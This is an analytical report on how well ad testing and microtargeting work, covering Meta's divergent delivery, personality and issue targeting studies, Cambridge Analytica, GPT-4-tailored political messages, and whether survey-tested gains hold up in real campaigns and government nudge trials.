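Most advertising platforms offer an A/B testing tool. At Meta, the tool randomly decides which users are eligible for ad A and which for ad B. An eligible user sees the ad only if it wins an auction, and the delivery algorithm may show A and B to different kinds of people. Researchers call this divergent delivery.

While helping the City of Detroit recruit staff in 2018, Braun and Schwartz tested 14 ads on Facebook and Instagram users aged 18 to 40 who lived near the city (*Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong*, 2024). Twelve ads offered work as a data analyst, patrol officer or domestic violence officer, and appealed to either ambition or public service, and to either reason or emotion. The other two were placebos promoting local charities. The researchers gave every ad the same target audience and didn't target by gender.

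Women made up 52.2% of the users who saw the domestic violence ads, which mostly showed women, but 47.4% of those who saw the ads with a male patrol officer. If women were twice as likely as men to apply, this difference of about 5 points would make one ad look about 3% better than an equally good alternative, which is more than most of the lifts that commercial tests find. The algorithm also uses many characteristics that advertisers can't see.

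Divergent delivery can even make the worse ad win. Braun and Schwartz illustrate this with two imaginary groups of users, Poets and Quants, and two ads, one about words and one about numbers. Both groups respond better to the Words ad, but Quants respond much more than Poets to either ad. The algorithm shows Numbers mostly to Quants:

| | Words ad | Numbers ad |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on Poets | 12 | 8 |
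| Effect on Quants | 31 | 29 |
| Share of viewers who are Quants | 42% | 74% |
| Average effect in the test | 20 | 24 |
| Average effect if 57% of both audiences were Quants | 23 | 20 |

The advertiser sees only the averages of 20 and 24, so it concludes that Numbers is better. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a comparison that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined. The advertiser can't correct for it by analysing Poets and Quants separately, because the platform doesn't reveal who belongs to which group.

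Such reversals may be more common in a test than in ordinary advertising, where the algorithm could stop showing an ad that was doing badly. In a test it has to keep showing both ads, so it shows the weaker one to the people most likely to respond.

Comparing each ad with a group that sees no ads doesn't solve this. It validly estimates each ad's effect on the people chosen to see it, but the difference between the two estimates still depends on the two audiences.

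### Can an advertiser test only the message?

Because most of them work for Meta, Burtch and colleagues could use data that outsiders can't. They studied 181,890 A/B tests and 3,204 of Meta's Lift tests, which compare users who are eligible to see an ad campaign with a control group that can't see it. For each test, they compared the groups on 14 characteristics, such as age and number of friends, and on 72 numbers that Meta's algorithm uses to summarise users' behaviour.

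The groups in the Lift tests were well balanced. Only 0.16% of the differences between them exceeded 0.2 standard deviations, a common threshold for a meaningful gap. In the A/B tests, 22% did. Many of those tests used different audiences or budgets by design, so the researchers looked at 46,912 tests in which both versions had the same settings, and found a smaller imbalance. When the objective was to get conversions, such as purchases, 14.4% of differences exceeded the threshold, compared with 5.1% when it was to reach people or make them aware of a product.

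Braun and Schwartz conclude that divergent delivery makes it impossible to isolate the effect of an ad's content. Burtch and colleagues think advertisers can come close by aiming to reach as many people as possible, choosing by hand where the ads appear, and making everything except the ad itself identical. The tests in their strictest sample also used single still images and showed them to each person about once. Only three of the 181,890 tests qualified, and these showed no clear imbalance. The researchers found 17 more qualifying tests by searching over two years, and another test that one of them ran on five ads gave similar results. These results suggest that careful settings help, but 21 tests are too few to show that they always work.

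An advertiser may not want to remove divergent delivery if it plans to run the winning ad on Facebook with the same settings. The algorithm will choose the audience then too, so the advertiser needs to know the combined effect of the message and the audience. Detroit, however, wanted lessons it could use in posters and at job fairs, where no algorithm would choose the audience. Even for advertisers who stay on Facebook, the winning ad may simply have reached more people who were going to buy anyway. Meta's A/B tests count only sales that Meta can link to an ad, and they have no control group without ads.

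The delivery algorithm can also make a political campaign's most persuadable voters expensive to reach. *Ad Delivery Algorithms* (Mislove, 2019) describes an experiment with political ads on Facebook in which the price of reaching a user depended on whether Facebook inferred that the user agreed with the ad. This makes it harder for campaigns to reach people with different political views, and campaigns may not notice because of how Facebook reports results. A test judged by cost per click could therefore favour a message that pleases supporters over one that would win over opponents. Survey tests such as Swayable's avoid this problem because no delivery algorithm chooses who sees each ad.

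## Matching messages to individual people

Microtargeting uses data such as age, party or past purchases to choose the right ad for each voter, whereas a delivery algorithm starts with an ad and looks for the right audience. Druckman (2023), in *Persuasive Political Targeting*, counts a message as targeted only if its content, messenger or setting matches something about the recipient. A campaign that just picks an audience, such as its likely supporters, and sends them all the same reminder to vote doesn't meet this definition.

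### When one message isn't best for everyone

Suppose half of a campaign's audience is older and half is younger. The campaign has an ad about hospitals and could add one of two ads about roads. The table gives each ad's effect in percentage points.

| | Older voters | Younger voters | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital ad | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Roads ad A | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Roads ad B | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

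If the campaign adds roads ad A, showing different ads to different age groups gains nothing. Older voters respond three times as strongly as younger ones, but the hospital ad works better in both groups, so everyone should see it. Knowing voters' ages might still help the campaign decide whom to advertise to.

With roads ad B, the ranking reverses among younger voters. Showing each group its better ad gives an average effect of (1.5 + 0.9)/2, or 1.2 points, compared with 1.0 for the hospital ad alone. The gain is 0.2 points, because younger voters gain 0.4 points and make up half of the audience. For any number of groups and messages, the gain is:

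Σ p × (effect of the group's best message − effect of the best single message in that group)

Here p is a group's share of the audience, and Σ means the sum over all groups. A group adds nothing to the sum if its best message is also the best one overall. Targeting helps only if the best message differs between groups, however much the groups differ in other ways.

Matching ads to voters by age also helps only if the age data are accurate enough. If the campaign got everyone's age wrong, older voters would see the roads ad and younger voters the hospital ad, for an average effect of 0.6 points. At 50% accuracy the average would be 0.9 points, which is worse than showing everyone the hospital ad. Matching is better only if the campaign classifies more than two-thirds of voters correctly.

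Going by the Swayable estimates, a perfect test of ten 2020 presidential ads would find one with an effect of about 1.37 points. If the electorate consisted of two equally large groups, and an ad's effects in the two groups were unrelated, targeting each group with its own best ad would raise the effect to about 1.59 points, or 16% more. If the effects in the two groups had a correlation of 0.5, the gain would be only 6%.

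Even that gain could disappear in a realistic test. With 717 people per ad, each group would have about 359, making its scores noisier than the overall scores. At a correlation of 0.5, picking each group's top scorer would do no better than showing everyone the overall winner. Dividing voters into more groups would raise the possible gain but leave fewer test subjects in each.

The correlation is probably fairly high, because the arguments tested by Blumenau and Lauderdale and the ads tested by Coppock and colleagues worked similarly on different kinds of people. Those results alone suggest that targeting adds little.

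### Learning which ad suits whom

The most direct test of targeting found a larger gain than this. In *Quantifying the Potential Persuasive Returns to Political Microtargeting* (2023), Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues compared targeted ads with the best single ad. They first randomly assigned more than 23,000 people either to watch one of many video ads or to join a control group that got only basic information, according to MIT News' *Study*. Some ads argued for an immigration bill called the U.S. Citizenship Act, and the others argued against a universal basic income, according to *political micro targeting peril or fizzer*, a summary by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin.

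The researchers used the responses to train a machine-learning model to predict which message would work best on a person with given characteristics. The model used one to four characteristics, depending on the person. According to Druckman, there were 26 messages, including appeals to values and to expert opinion. The researchers then recruited more than 5,000 new people. Some formed another control group, and the rest saw the message the model chose for them, the message that had scored best overall, or a message picked at random.

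On average across the two policies, the targeted messages were about 70% more persuasive than the best single message. Druckman adds that they were three times as persuasive as messages picked at random. If a random message moved opinion by 1 point, the best single message would move it by about 1.8 points and the targeted messages by 3. Choosing the best single message would therefore add about 0.8 points, and matching messages to people would add another 1.2.

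The advantage varied a lot between the policies. On immigration, targeting was more than twice as persuasive as the best single message, according to Gilbert + Tobin. The average advantage was 70%, so it must have been smaller than that on basic income. The estimates must be fairly imprecise, because the 5,000 people were divided among two policies and four conditions.

Targeting on one characteristic, such as party, worked as well as targeting on several. This makes sense if most of the reversals occur between the parties. Adding characteristics also leaves less data on each type of person. With 23,000 people and 26 messages, there were at most about 900 people per message. Four yes-or-no characteristics define 16 types of person, which leaves about 55 people of each type to test each message. A machine-learning model can reduce the noise from such small samples by using data from similar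 types, but it can't remove all of it.

Tappin and colleagues also studied a campaign that aimed to move people to the left in general and could choose among ads on several issues. Targeting did slightly worse than showing everyone the best single ad, but clearly better than running untested ads. One likely reason it didn't beat the best single ad is that an ad on a popular issue is popular with most groups, so the ranking of ads rarely reverses from one group to another.

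The data for such targeting needn't be expensive. At the $2.50 per respondent that Hewitt and colleagues assume, surveying 23,000 people would cost about $57,500, less than producing four television ads. But a campaign has to train the model on survey answers, since it can't see how people voted.

In *Does Microtargeting Work?*, Jacobs-Harukawa ran a smaller experiment on 28 October 2020, shortly before the presidential election, using five real Trump ads that attacked Joe Biden on subjects from gun rights to the treatment of veterans. He chose ads that clearly addressed different audiences and seemed unlikely to include a single best ad. This made the most effective ad more likely to differ between people than it would among a typical campaign's drafts. The first 1,500 people saw ads at random. He used their answers to train a model on traits such as age, race, income and ideology, and the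 model then picked the ad for each of the next 900 people.

Targeting had no detectable effect on the whole sample. Among 586 people who belonged to neither party and hadn't yet voted, it increased the share who disliked Biden by 8.7 percentage points and cut the share intending to vote for him by 7.1 points. Jacobs-Harukawa calculates that 98% of the effect in this group came from better matching of ads to people rather than from showing the better ads more often.

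Those figures are suspiciously large. The average presidential ad in the Swayable tests gained 0.85 points compared with no ad, whereas 7.1 points is the estimated difference between a well-chosen ad and a random one. With 586 people, a difference had to be around 7 or 8 points to reach statistical significance, so any significant estimate was bound to be large. The result for votes also isn't significant under another standard method of analysis. The assignment wasn't random, because everyone in the untargeted group took the survey first, although the two groups had similar characteristics.

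Jacobs-Harukawa argues that a 7.1-point drop among unaligned voters could have flipped Arizona, where they make up 35% of registered voters and Biden won by 0.3 points. About an eighth of the drop would need to carry over to the ballot. Even an eighth is optimistic, because a viewing in a survey appears to move votes more than a hundred times as much as a viewing at home.

### Targeting in real elections

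Some of the clearest examples of targeted messages backfiring with the wrong audience involve language and group identity. Druckman describes experiments by Flores and Coppock (2018), in which Spanish-language versions of ads won more support than identical English ones among bilingual voters but lost support among people who spoke only English. Hersh and Schaffner (2013) found that appeals to groups such as Latinos and born-again Christians did little to persuade members of those groups and significantly put off other people who saw them. A campaign with an unreliable voter list could easily lose more support from mismatched messages than it gains from correctly matched ones.

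Campaigns can also match the issue to the voter. Endres (2020) studied 2012 presidential campaign messages that stressed a position the voter shared with Mitt Romney. In Druckman's account, Democrats and independents who received them became more likely to support Romney or to abstain. Republicans who received a message they disagreed with became somewhat more likely to abstain.

*Effects of an issue-based microtargeting campaign* (2022) describes a field experiment in the Dutch city of Utrecht before its 2018 council election. The researchers asked residents which issue mattered most to them, then sent some of them a postcard on that issue in the style of the PvdA, the Dutch Labour Party. Recipients said they were more likely to vote for the party than the control group did, but they didn't vote for it at a higher rate. The analysis covers only 51 recipients and 35 people in the control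 group, and 16 parties were running, so the experiment could hardly have detected a change in votes. Because the control group got no postcard, the experiment also can't show whether a general Labour postcard would have worked just as well.

Haenschen and Jennings (2019) found that targeted online ads raised turnout, but only among young voters in competitive districts. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024) cites a later study by Haenschen that also found higher turnout in close contests, when the ads dealt with prominent issues. The second result makes the first more convincing, but a comparison with untargeted ads would be needed to show that the matching itself raised turnout.

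### Personality and Facebook Likes

Psychological targeting matches messages to people's personality instead of their age or party. Matz, Kosinski and colleagues (2017), in *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion*, tested this with Facebook ads. Facebook let advertisers select users by the pages they had "liked", but not by personality, so the researchers used a database of users who had taken a personality test to find which Likes went with which traits. Liking the science-fiction series *Stargate*, for example, suggested introversion.

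Researchers advertised a British beauty retailer to women whose Facebook Likes suggested they were introverted or extraverted, using ads written for each type. They also advertised a crossword app to people whose Likes suggested high or low openness to experience (a preference for novelty over convention). Each audience received both matching and mismatched ads. The table shows how many people per 100,000 reached bought something or installed the app.

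| Audience | Matching ad | Mismatched ad |
|---|---|---|
| Introverts (beauty retailer) | 15.9 | 8.1 |
| Extraverts (beauty retailer) | 14.4 | 11.4 |
| Low openness (crossword app) | 956 | 415 |
| High openness (crossword app) | 478 | 537 |

Matz and colleagues report that matching made purchases from a beauty retailer 54% more likely but had no effect on clicks. For an app, it raised clicks by 38% and made installations 31% more likely. The retailer's campaign reached more than 3.1 million women but produced only 390 sales, so matching added about one sale for every 19,000 women reached.

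These lifts compare matching ads with mismatched ones, which an advertiser would have no reason to run. The beauty retailer's realistic alternative was to show everyone the ad for introverts. If the two audiences were equally large, that would have produced about 13.6 sales per 100,000, and matching would have produced 15.1, or 11% more. This gain depends on extraverts buying more after seeing the ad for extraverts than after seeing the one for introverts, and a difference as large as theirs would arise by chance about one time in 11.

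For the crossword app, the ad for people low in openness did better in both audiences, though only slightly among those high in openness. Sending it to everyone would have produced about 4% more installations than matching did. The reported 31% lift mainly reflects that ad's large advantage among people low in openness.

In a third campaign, Matz and colleagues found that the players a game company was already targeting were mostly introverted. They replaced the company's usual slogan about intense action with one about winding down after a hard day, and installations rose by about 15%. The campaign had only one audience, so the new slogan may simply have been better for everybody, though the researchers' further analysis suggests that this wasn't the whole explanation.

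Eckles, Gordon and Johnson (2018) objected that Facebook had not randomly assigned users to the ads, so each ad may have reached different kinds of people. Matz and colleagues replied that Facebook's optimization was highly unlikely to explain their results. An algorithm that merely favoured one ad wouldn't produce the beauty retailer's pattern, in which the matching ad did better with both audiences, but an algorithm that finds likely buyers separately for each ad might. Another warning sign is that twice as many people low in openness saw the matching crossword ad as saw the other one. The objection is strong enough that the reported lifts shouldn't be treated as estimates of the messages' effects alone.

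Matz and colleagues argue that their figures are conservative because they inferred personality from a single Like per person. With fuller profiles, fewer people would be misclassified, but that couldn't help with the crossword ads unless some group preferred the ad that did worse overall.

### Cambridge Analytica

Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy, claimed it could match political messages to voters' personalities, as Matz and colleagues tried to do with cosmetics ads. Its chief executive, Alexander Nix, boasted in 2016 that the company could sway voters by inferring their personalities from personal data and playing on their psychological vulnerabilities. It worked on Donald Trump's 2016 campaign and obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users. The company closed in 2018 after several countries opened investigations.

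The investigations found serious misuse of data but didn't show that the method worked. In 2019 the US Federal Trade Commission found that the company had deceived Facebook users to collect their information. A British parliamentary committee concluded the same year that targeting people's fears and prejudices was contributing to a "democratic crisis", as Simchon and colleagues recount. The committee was judging the danger of the practice and had no experiment that measured its effect.

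The Information Commissioner, Britain's data protection regulator, finished its investigation in 2020. It reported that Cambridge Analytica had relied largely on commercially available data and standard analytical tools, and that the company's own staff had worried about the leadership's claims of influence. The Commissioner found no involvement in the Brexit referendum beyond some early enquiries, although Simchon and colleagues write that the company was involved in Vote Leave's campaign. They agree that the company's claims were probably exaggerated.

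Nobody compared voters who saw the company's ads with a randomly chosen group who didn't, so the ads' effect is unknown. The other evidence suggests that it was small. Even a campaign that accurately infers people's personalities from their Likes may have nothing especially persuasive to tell them. If a presidential ad gains one vote per 20,000 viewings, and matching it to personality improves it by the 11% calculated for the beauty retailer, the matching gains about one extra vote per 180,000 viewings.

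### Messages written for one person

A campaign can use a language model to personalize messages without drafting them in advance. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) tested this on 8,587 Americans in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*. Participants first gave their age, ethnicity, occupation, party and six other details. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, then wrote each of them an argument of about 200 words for a position on digital privacy, sanctions on China, NATO or renewable energy.

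Some participants read a message tailored to between one and nine of their personal details, and others read one tailored to incorrect details. A third group read an argument GPT-4 wrote without any personal data, and a control group read nothing. The researchers told the model to use the personal data to choose its arguments and tone, but not to mention the data openly.

Correctly tailored messages moved opinion by 4.83 percentage points on average, compared with 6.20 for generic ones. The difference could be due to chance (p = 0.226), but based on the p-value, tailoring is unlikely to have helped by more than about 0.8 points. On China and NATO, the tailored messages were significantly less persuasive than the generic ones. They did somewhat better on digital privacy, though not significantly, and no kind of message had a clear effect on views of renewable energy, which most people already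 supported. Each additional detail added 0.13 points, which was not statistically significant either.

Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that the best arguments may appeal to almost everybody, or that GPT-4 may inaccurately represent what particular groups believe. It may also reduce a group to its most common view and write stereotyped messages. In 2023, they tested only one model and one way of prompting it, so a newer model might do better.

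Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, reached a similar result with GPT-4. They ran one experiment on immigration, with 1,862 people, and one on how schools handle political topics, with 1,819. The model always argued against the participant's existing view. Some people read a generic message, others read a customized one, and two other groups had a six-turn conversation with the model. The successful approaches moved attitudes by about 2.5 to 4 points, and customized messages weren't clearly better than generic ones.

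Argyle and colleagues estimate that their experiment could reliably detect differences larger than about 1.5 points. If a generic message has an effect of 3 points, a 70% gain like the one in Tappin and colleagues' study would add 2.1 points, and they would probably have noticed it. They could easily have missed a 25% gain, which would add only 0.75 points. A campaign that already owned the data would still want a 25% gain, so the experiment doesn't show that customization is useless.

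Other researchers have found an advantage to matching. Simchon and colleagues asked people in Britain to rate the persuasiveness of ten real political ads on a five-point scale and to take a test of openness to experience. Ratings fell by 0.07 to 0.08 points for each standard deviation of mismatch between the reader and the ad. When ChatGPT rewrote ads for people with high or low openness, the drop was 0.03 points. With GPT-3, an older model, it was 0.01 points and not statistically significant.

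Simchon and colleagues calculate that matching would persuade another 2,490 of every 100,000 people, which they say could matter in a close election. But they count a person as persuaded when that person's rating of the ad passes the midpoint of the scale, which doesn't mean the person changed their mind or their vote. Stafford, in *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor*, also points out that the differences between the ads, and between the people rating them, are far larger than the effect of matching. A campaign could probably gain more by choosing a better ad for everyone.

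*The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz and others, 2024) extended the approach to consumer products and to moral values, for example by appealing to loyalty in a message about climate change. It found that matched messages did better. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and others, 2025) calls the benefits of microtargeting "well-established", which is too strong for changes in political attitudes, given the results with GPT-4.

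Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had people debate either another person or GPT-4. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) notes that GPT-4 outperformed the human debaters when it had demographic information about its opponent. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) reports that personalization raised the odds of persuasion by 81.2% compared with a persuader without personal data. But that persuader was a human, so the figure combines the effect of the data with the effect of replacing a person with GPT-4. The increase is also in odds, not in probability. If half of the participants would have moved towards a human opponent's view, about 64% would have moved towards GPT-4's.

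Results for charitable giving are mixed too. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), personalized appeals brought in larger donations than generic ones in one experiment but not in the other. Appeals personalized for the wrong kind of person did worse in both. The evidence is still limited. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found that only one of the studies it reviewed explicitly used personalization.

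### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from what researchers compare the matched message with. In Hackenburg and Margetts's experiment, correctly tailored messages had an effect of 4.83 points and wrongly tailored ones 3.12 points. A comparison of only those two groups would have made correctly tailored messages look about 55% more persuasive, nearly the same as the lift for the beauty retailer. But they were 22% less persuasive than the generic message. Neither difference is statistically significant, but the example shows that researchers who don't test a generic message can mistake the harm from bad tailoring for a benefit of tailoring well.

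The benefit of targeting also depends on how strong the generic message is. Tappin and colleagues chose theirs by testing it on thousands of people, and targeting still beat it on single policies. Hackenburg and Margetts called their generic condition the "best message", but they produced it by asking GPT-4 for a persuasive argument. Tailoring failed to beat even this easier comparison, which makes their result more discouraging for personalization by language models.

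A likely explanation is that the two teams used different kinds of data. Tappin and colleagues' model learned from how thousands of people had responded to each message. GPT-4 had to predict what would persuade someone from their personal details alone. Experts can barely predict which message works best on the public as a whole, and predicting which one works best on a 50-year-old Catholic nurse is harder. In Argyle and colleagues' experiments, the customized messages differed from the generic ones in style but made largely the same arguments. If the best argument differs between groups, rewording a single argument won't achieve the gain from giving each group its own.

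This suggests that language models might personalize better if developers trained them on people's responses instead of relying on prompts. As in any other test, though, each added detail about the recipient would leave fewer similar people to learn from. *Sensed but Not Told* cites large studies in which targeting added little to strong generic prompts.

The results also depend on which outcome is measured. Participants in Hackenburg and Margetts's experiment were about 4 points more likely to judge a correctly tailored message persuasive to someone somewhat like themselves, but it didn't change their own opinions any more than a generic one did. Simchon and colleagues defend the use of ratings by citing a correlation of 0.41 between perceived persuasiveness and attitudes or intentions. That correlation leaves about 83% of the variation in attitudes unexplained, so a message could feel more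 relevant without being more convincing.

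## Whether gains found in tests survive outside them

An ad seems to have more than a hundred times as much effect on votes when people watch it in a survey as when they see it at home. Surveys can still be a good way to choose between ads, because if every ad lost 99% of its effect outside the survey, an ad that was 50% more effective than average would still be 50% more effective than average.

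Most estimates of the return to testing assume that the messages' average effect and the differences between them shrink by the same factor outside the test, which this report calls proportional scaling. Hewitt and colleagues use this assumption in their simulations and write that, to the best of their knowledge, it "has never been tested". Campaigns that choose their ads by survey also rely on it.

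Testing directly whether these gains hold up in a real campaign would require an enormous sample. In a Senate race, an advantage of 100 airings is worth about 0.038 percentage points, so an ad 50% better than average would add another 0.019 points. To measure that difference with a standard error half its size, researchers would need about 55 million voters per ad. With an advantage of 1,000 airings, they would still need about 550,000 voters per ad, and they would have to compare many ads.

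### Relative and absolute gains

In the earlier example of ten presidential ads, the winner of a realistic survey test was 0.22 points better than the average ad, a relative gain of about 25%. An ad gains only about 0.005 points per viewing at home. If the winner's advantage shrinks in proportion, it falls to about 0.00125 points, or one extra vote per 80,000 viewings. The relative gain would still be 25%, which would cut the price of a presidential vote from $365 to about $292, not counting the cost of the test. The absolute gain better reflects how easily an improved message can change any one person's mind.

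Proportional scaling combines two claims, which could fail separately. If the ads' effects follow bell curves in both settings, the winner's expected relative gain in the field is:

r × ρ × m(k) × τ_F/μ_F

As before, ρ is the test's accuracy and m(k) is the expected lead of the best of k drafts, in standard deviations. μ_F and τ_F are the average and spread of the ads' effects in the field. The new term, r, is the correlation between the ads' true effects in the survey and their true effects in the field. Proportional scaling requires r to be 1 and τ_F/μ_F to be the same as in the survey.

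The ratio of spread to average effect could be higher or lower in the field. For example, respondents who want to please the researchers might add 0.3 points to every ad's apparent effect. If the survey shows an average effect of 1 point and a spread of 0.51, the real average is 0.7 points but the spread is still 0.51, so the real ratio is 0.73. Testing would then be worth more than the simulations imply. If people at home barely notice the details that make one ad better than another, the ratio would be lower and testing would be worth less.

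A correlation below 1 can only reduce the gain. The table applies the formula to the two testing plans described earlier, in which a campaign with $1 million tests five drafts and one with $5 million tests 20. It shows the change in votes compared with not testing, after paying for the test and the extra drafts, if the ratio of spread to average stays at 0.51.

| Correlation between survey and field effects (r) | $1 million campaign | $5 million campaign |
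|---|---|---|
| 1 | +31% | +63% |
| 0.75 | +21% | +44% |
| 0.5 | +10% | +25% |
| 0.25 | about 0 | +7% |
| 0 | −11% | −12% |

Testing can therefore be worth its cost even if survey results predict field results only moderately well. The smaller campaign breaks even at a correlation of about 0.26 between the two, and the larger one at about 0.16. But the gain shrinks quickly as the correlation falls, so a campaign that expects a low correlation should spend less on testing than these plans include.

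### Do surveys pick the right message?

The best evidence that gains found in tests survive outside them comes from research on other kinds of persuasion. O'Keefe (2021), in *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes*, examined 317 studies of 22 ways to vary a message. He compared how much better one version did than another on attitudes, intentions and behaviour within the same study. The versions' relative effectiveness was "strikingly similar" on all three, which is encouraging for campaigns that choose their ads by survey.

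A match between the average effects on attitudes and behaviour is weaker evidence about any particular pair of ads. The average difference between two versions of a message is usually small, so the averages could match even if, in individual studies, the version that changed attitudes more was often not the one that changed behaviour more. Measuring both outcomes in one study also keeps the conditions of exposure the same, whereas a campaign tests an ad in a survey and then shows it to people at home.

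Coppock and Green (2015), in *Assessing the Correspondence between Experimental Results Obtained in the Lab and Field*, examined the change of setting more directly by reanalysing social science experiments that researchers had run in parallel in the lab and the field. The rank correlation between the two sets of results was 0.73, where 1 would mean that both put the effects in the same order. At that level, the lab and the field would agree on which of two randomly chosen effects was larger about three times in four. The article's errata correct six misstated claims but leave the correlation and the main conclusion unchanged.

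We can't put 0.73 directly into the formula. Sampling error in the experiments lowers the correlation, so the true correlation may be higher. But effects probably vary much more across experiments on different subjects than across ten drafts for one candidate, and effects that are far apart are easier to rank. If the drafts' effects were half as spread out and the lab and field disagreed by as much as before, the correlation would fall from 0.73 to about 0.47. According to the table, the $5 million campaign would then gain about 23% from testing instead of 63%.

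Agreement between lab and field results also varies by subject. Greg Mitchell, a social psychologist at the University of Virginia School of Law, compared 217 pairs of lab and field results from 82 meta-analyses. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Do Great Results in the Lab Hold Up in the Field*, he found close agreement overall but major differences between fields, with much closer agreement in industrial and organizational psychology than in the others. A campaign therefore can't assume that its own tests predict field results as well as the average psychology experiment does.

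A 2022 study by Koning, Hasan and Chatterji, cited by Hewitt and colleagues, found that businesses that experiment on their products perform better, partly because the whole organization learns from the experiments. If so, a test may be useful even when its winner does no better than the other drafts outside the test, because staff learn something about their audience. That benefit would be smaller in politics if the features of a good ad change from one election to the next.

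### When effects fade at different speeds

Most ad tests measure opinions right after people see the ad, but an ad that airs in September has to influence a vote in November. If every ad's effect fades at the same rate, fading doesn't change which ad is best. But Hewitt and colleagues point out that some ads might work better at first while others last longer.

Suppose ad A gains 1.5 points and loses half of its remaining effect every week, while ad B gains 1 point and takes four weeks to lose half. A would score higher in a survey, but by the sixth day B would be slightly ahead. After four weeks, B's effect would still be 0.5 points, compared with 0.09 for A. The campaign would do better to air A in the last few days before the election and B earlier. Hewitt and colleagues say there is little evidence on whether messages fade at such different rates, and cite only one exception.

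They did find evidence that a test result stays useful for some time. They reanalysed several studies in which researchers tested policy ads and then tested the same ads again six months later. Ads that did better in the first test also tended to do better in the second. Coppock and colleagues also got similar results when they retested ads during the 2016 campaign. This suggests that a campaign can use a test in spring to choose an ad for autumn. But the retests don't show which ads have lasting effects, because that would require following up with the people who saw the ads the first time.

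How long effects last seems to depend on the message and the setting. The 5-point gain from Rick Perry's television ads in Texas disappeared within a week. In *Dynamic Persuasion*, Baum, Berinsky and colleagues (2025) found that one short clip or article of partisan news could still influence opinions more than a week later, although the evidence was stronger for some effects than others. Researchers and commentators have generally expected the effects of a single exposure to partisan news to fade quickly.

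Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that, after five to ten months, conversations with AI systems were still more persuasive than conversations with people, though both had lost most of their effect. The study compared two very different persuaders, so the result may not apply to a choice between similar ads.

A campaign could survey its test subjects again a few weeks after they saw the ads, but that would be expensive. If the ads' effects and the differences between them had shrunk by 80%, the campaign would need 25 times as many respondents to rank the ads as accurately. A campaign that surveyed 717 people per ad in an immediate test would need about 18,000 per ad in a delayed one. For most campaigns, an immediate test that might favour the wrong ad is probably still better than a delayed test whose results are mostly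 noise.

### Why government trials found smaller effects

*RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) is one of the largest comparisons between published experiments and routine practice. It covers "nudges", such as simpler letters and well-timed reminders, which try to change behaviour without restricting people's options or significantly changing their financial incentives. Two units that ran such trials for American federal and local governments shared their complete records, including the failures.

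In studies from academic journals, nudges raised the share of people who took the desired action by an average of 8.7 percentage points, or 33.4% over the control group. In 126 government trials covering 23 million people, the average increase was 1.4 points, or 8.0%.

Much of the gap arose because trials with disappointing results were less likely to appear in journals. DellaVigna and Linos's 2020 working paper, *RCTs to Scale*, shows how small samples made this worse. In the 26 published trials, a typical nudge had 484 recipients, enough to reliably detect effects of 6.3 points or more. In the government trials, a typical nudge had 10,006 recipients, enough to detect effects as small as 0.8 points.

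In a trial with 484 recipients, an estimate had to be at least about 4.4 points to be statistically significant. If a nudge's true effect were 1.4 points, only about one such trial in 11 would find a significant benefit, and its estimate would be at least three times the true effect.

The published results suggest that this kind of selection took place. Studies whose strongest result was just above the usual threshold for significance outnumbered those whose strongest result was just below it by more than four to one. The government trials showed no such jump. The draft estimates that a trial without a significant result had about a 10% chance of being published. Correcting for this reduced the average effect in the published studies to 3.2 points, with a standard error of 1.9.

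The draft concluded that selective publication and small samples could explain the whole gap. The published version attributes about 70% of the gap to them, roughly 5 of the 7.3 points. Most of the rest comes from differences between the nudges. For example, the academics' nudges more often involved meeting people in person, while the government units relied more on letters and emails. The academics' involvement doesn't seem to explain the difference, since government trials with academics on the team had an average effect of only 1.0 point.

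Most of this decline therefore came from earlier estimates being too high, not from messages losing persuasive power between the test and the field. The two sets of trials also tested different nudges, so we can't learn from the study whether the best message in a small test would still be the best when a government used it widely. Campaigns have reason to distrust published success stories. A campaign's own complete test records won't have this problem, although the winning draft's score will still be too high.

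People who had worked on nudges seem to have learned to expect smaller effects. Forecasters' median prediction for the government trials was 4 points, while nudge practitioners predicted 1.95, much closer to the actual 1.4.

Some effects may also shrink for reasons that better statistics can't correct. *Scaling Nudges* (2025) examines two of these, people's existing motivation and the effect of substitution. For example, a reminder might work well on volunteers who already want to save but badly on the general public. It might also lead people to put more into one savings account and less into another. If a trial recorded only the first account, the transfer would look like a success.

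### Clicks and ratings in place of votes

When a campaign tests its ads by measuring clicks, its gain in votes depends on how well clicks predict votes. In the formula, r is then the correlation between an ad's effect on clicks and its effect on votes. A website with millions of visitors can measure clicks almost perfectly, so ρ is close to 1. But if r is 0.3, the campaign gets only 30% of the gain it would get from measuring votes perfectly.

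The realistic survey of ten presidential ads had an accuracy of about 0.41. If the ads' effects in the survey correlated at 0.75 with their effects on real votes, the campaign would get about 31% of the maximum gain. In this example, a survey of about 7,000 people is as useful as a click test on millions. Adding visitors to the click test wouldn't help, because its remaining error comes from measuring the wrong outcome.

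Measuring clicks can overstate an ad's benefit, as with eBay's search ads, but it can also miss a real one. Matching the beauty retailer's ads to women's personalities raised purchases but not clicks, so a test based on clicks would have found no benefit.

Sign-ups are closer to what a fundraiser wants, but they are still a proxy for donations. The Obama campaign's email tests counted donations directly.

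Results also differ somewhat depending on whether voters are asked if they like a candidate or how they will vote. In the 2020 presidential tests, the average ad improved opinions of the candidate by 0.96 points, with a spread of 0.44 points, and vote choice by 0.85 points, with a spread of 0.34. Opinions are therefore a little easier to move, and differences between ads are easier to detect. But ads that improve opinions may not win votes, as with the pushier ads.

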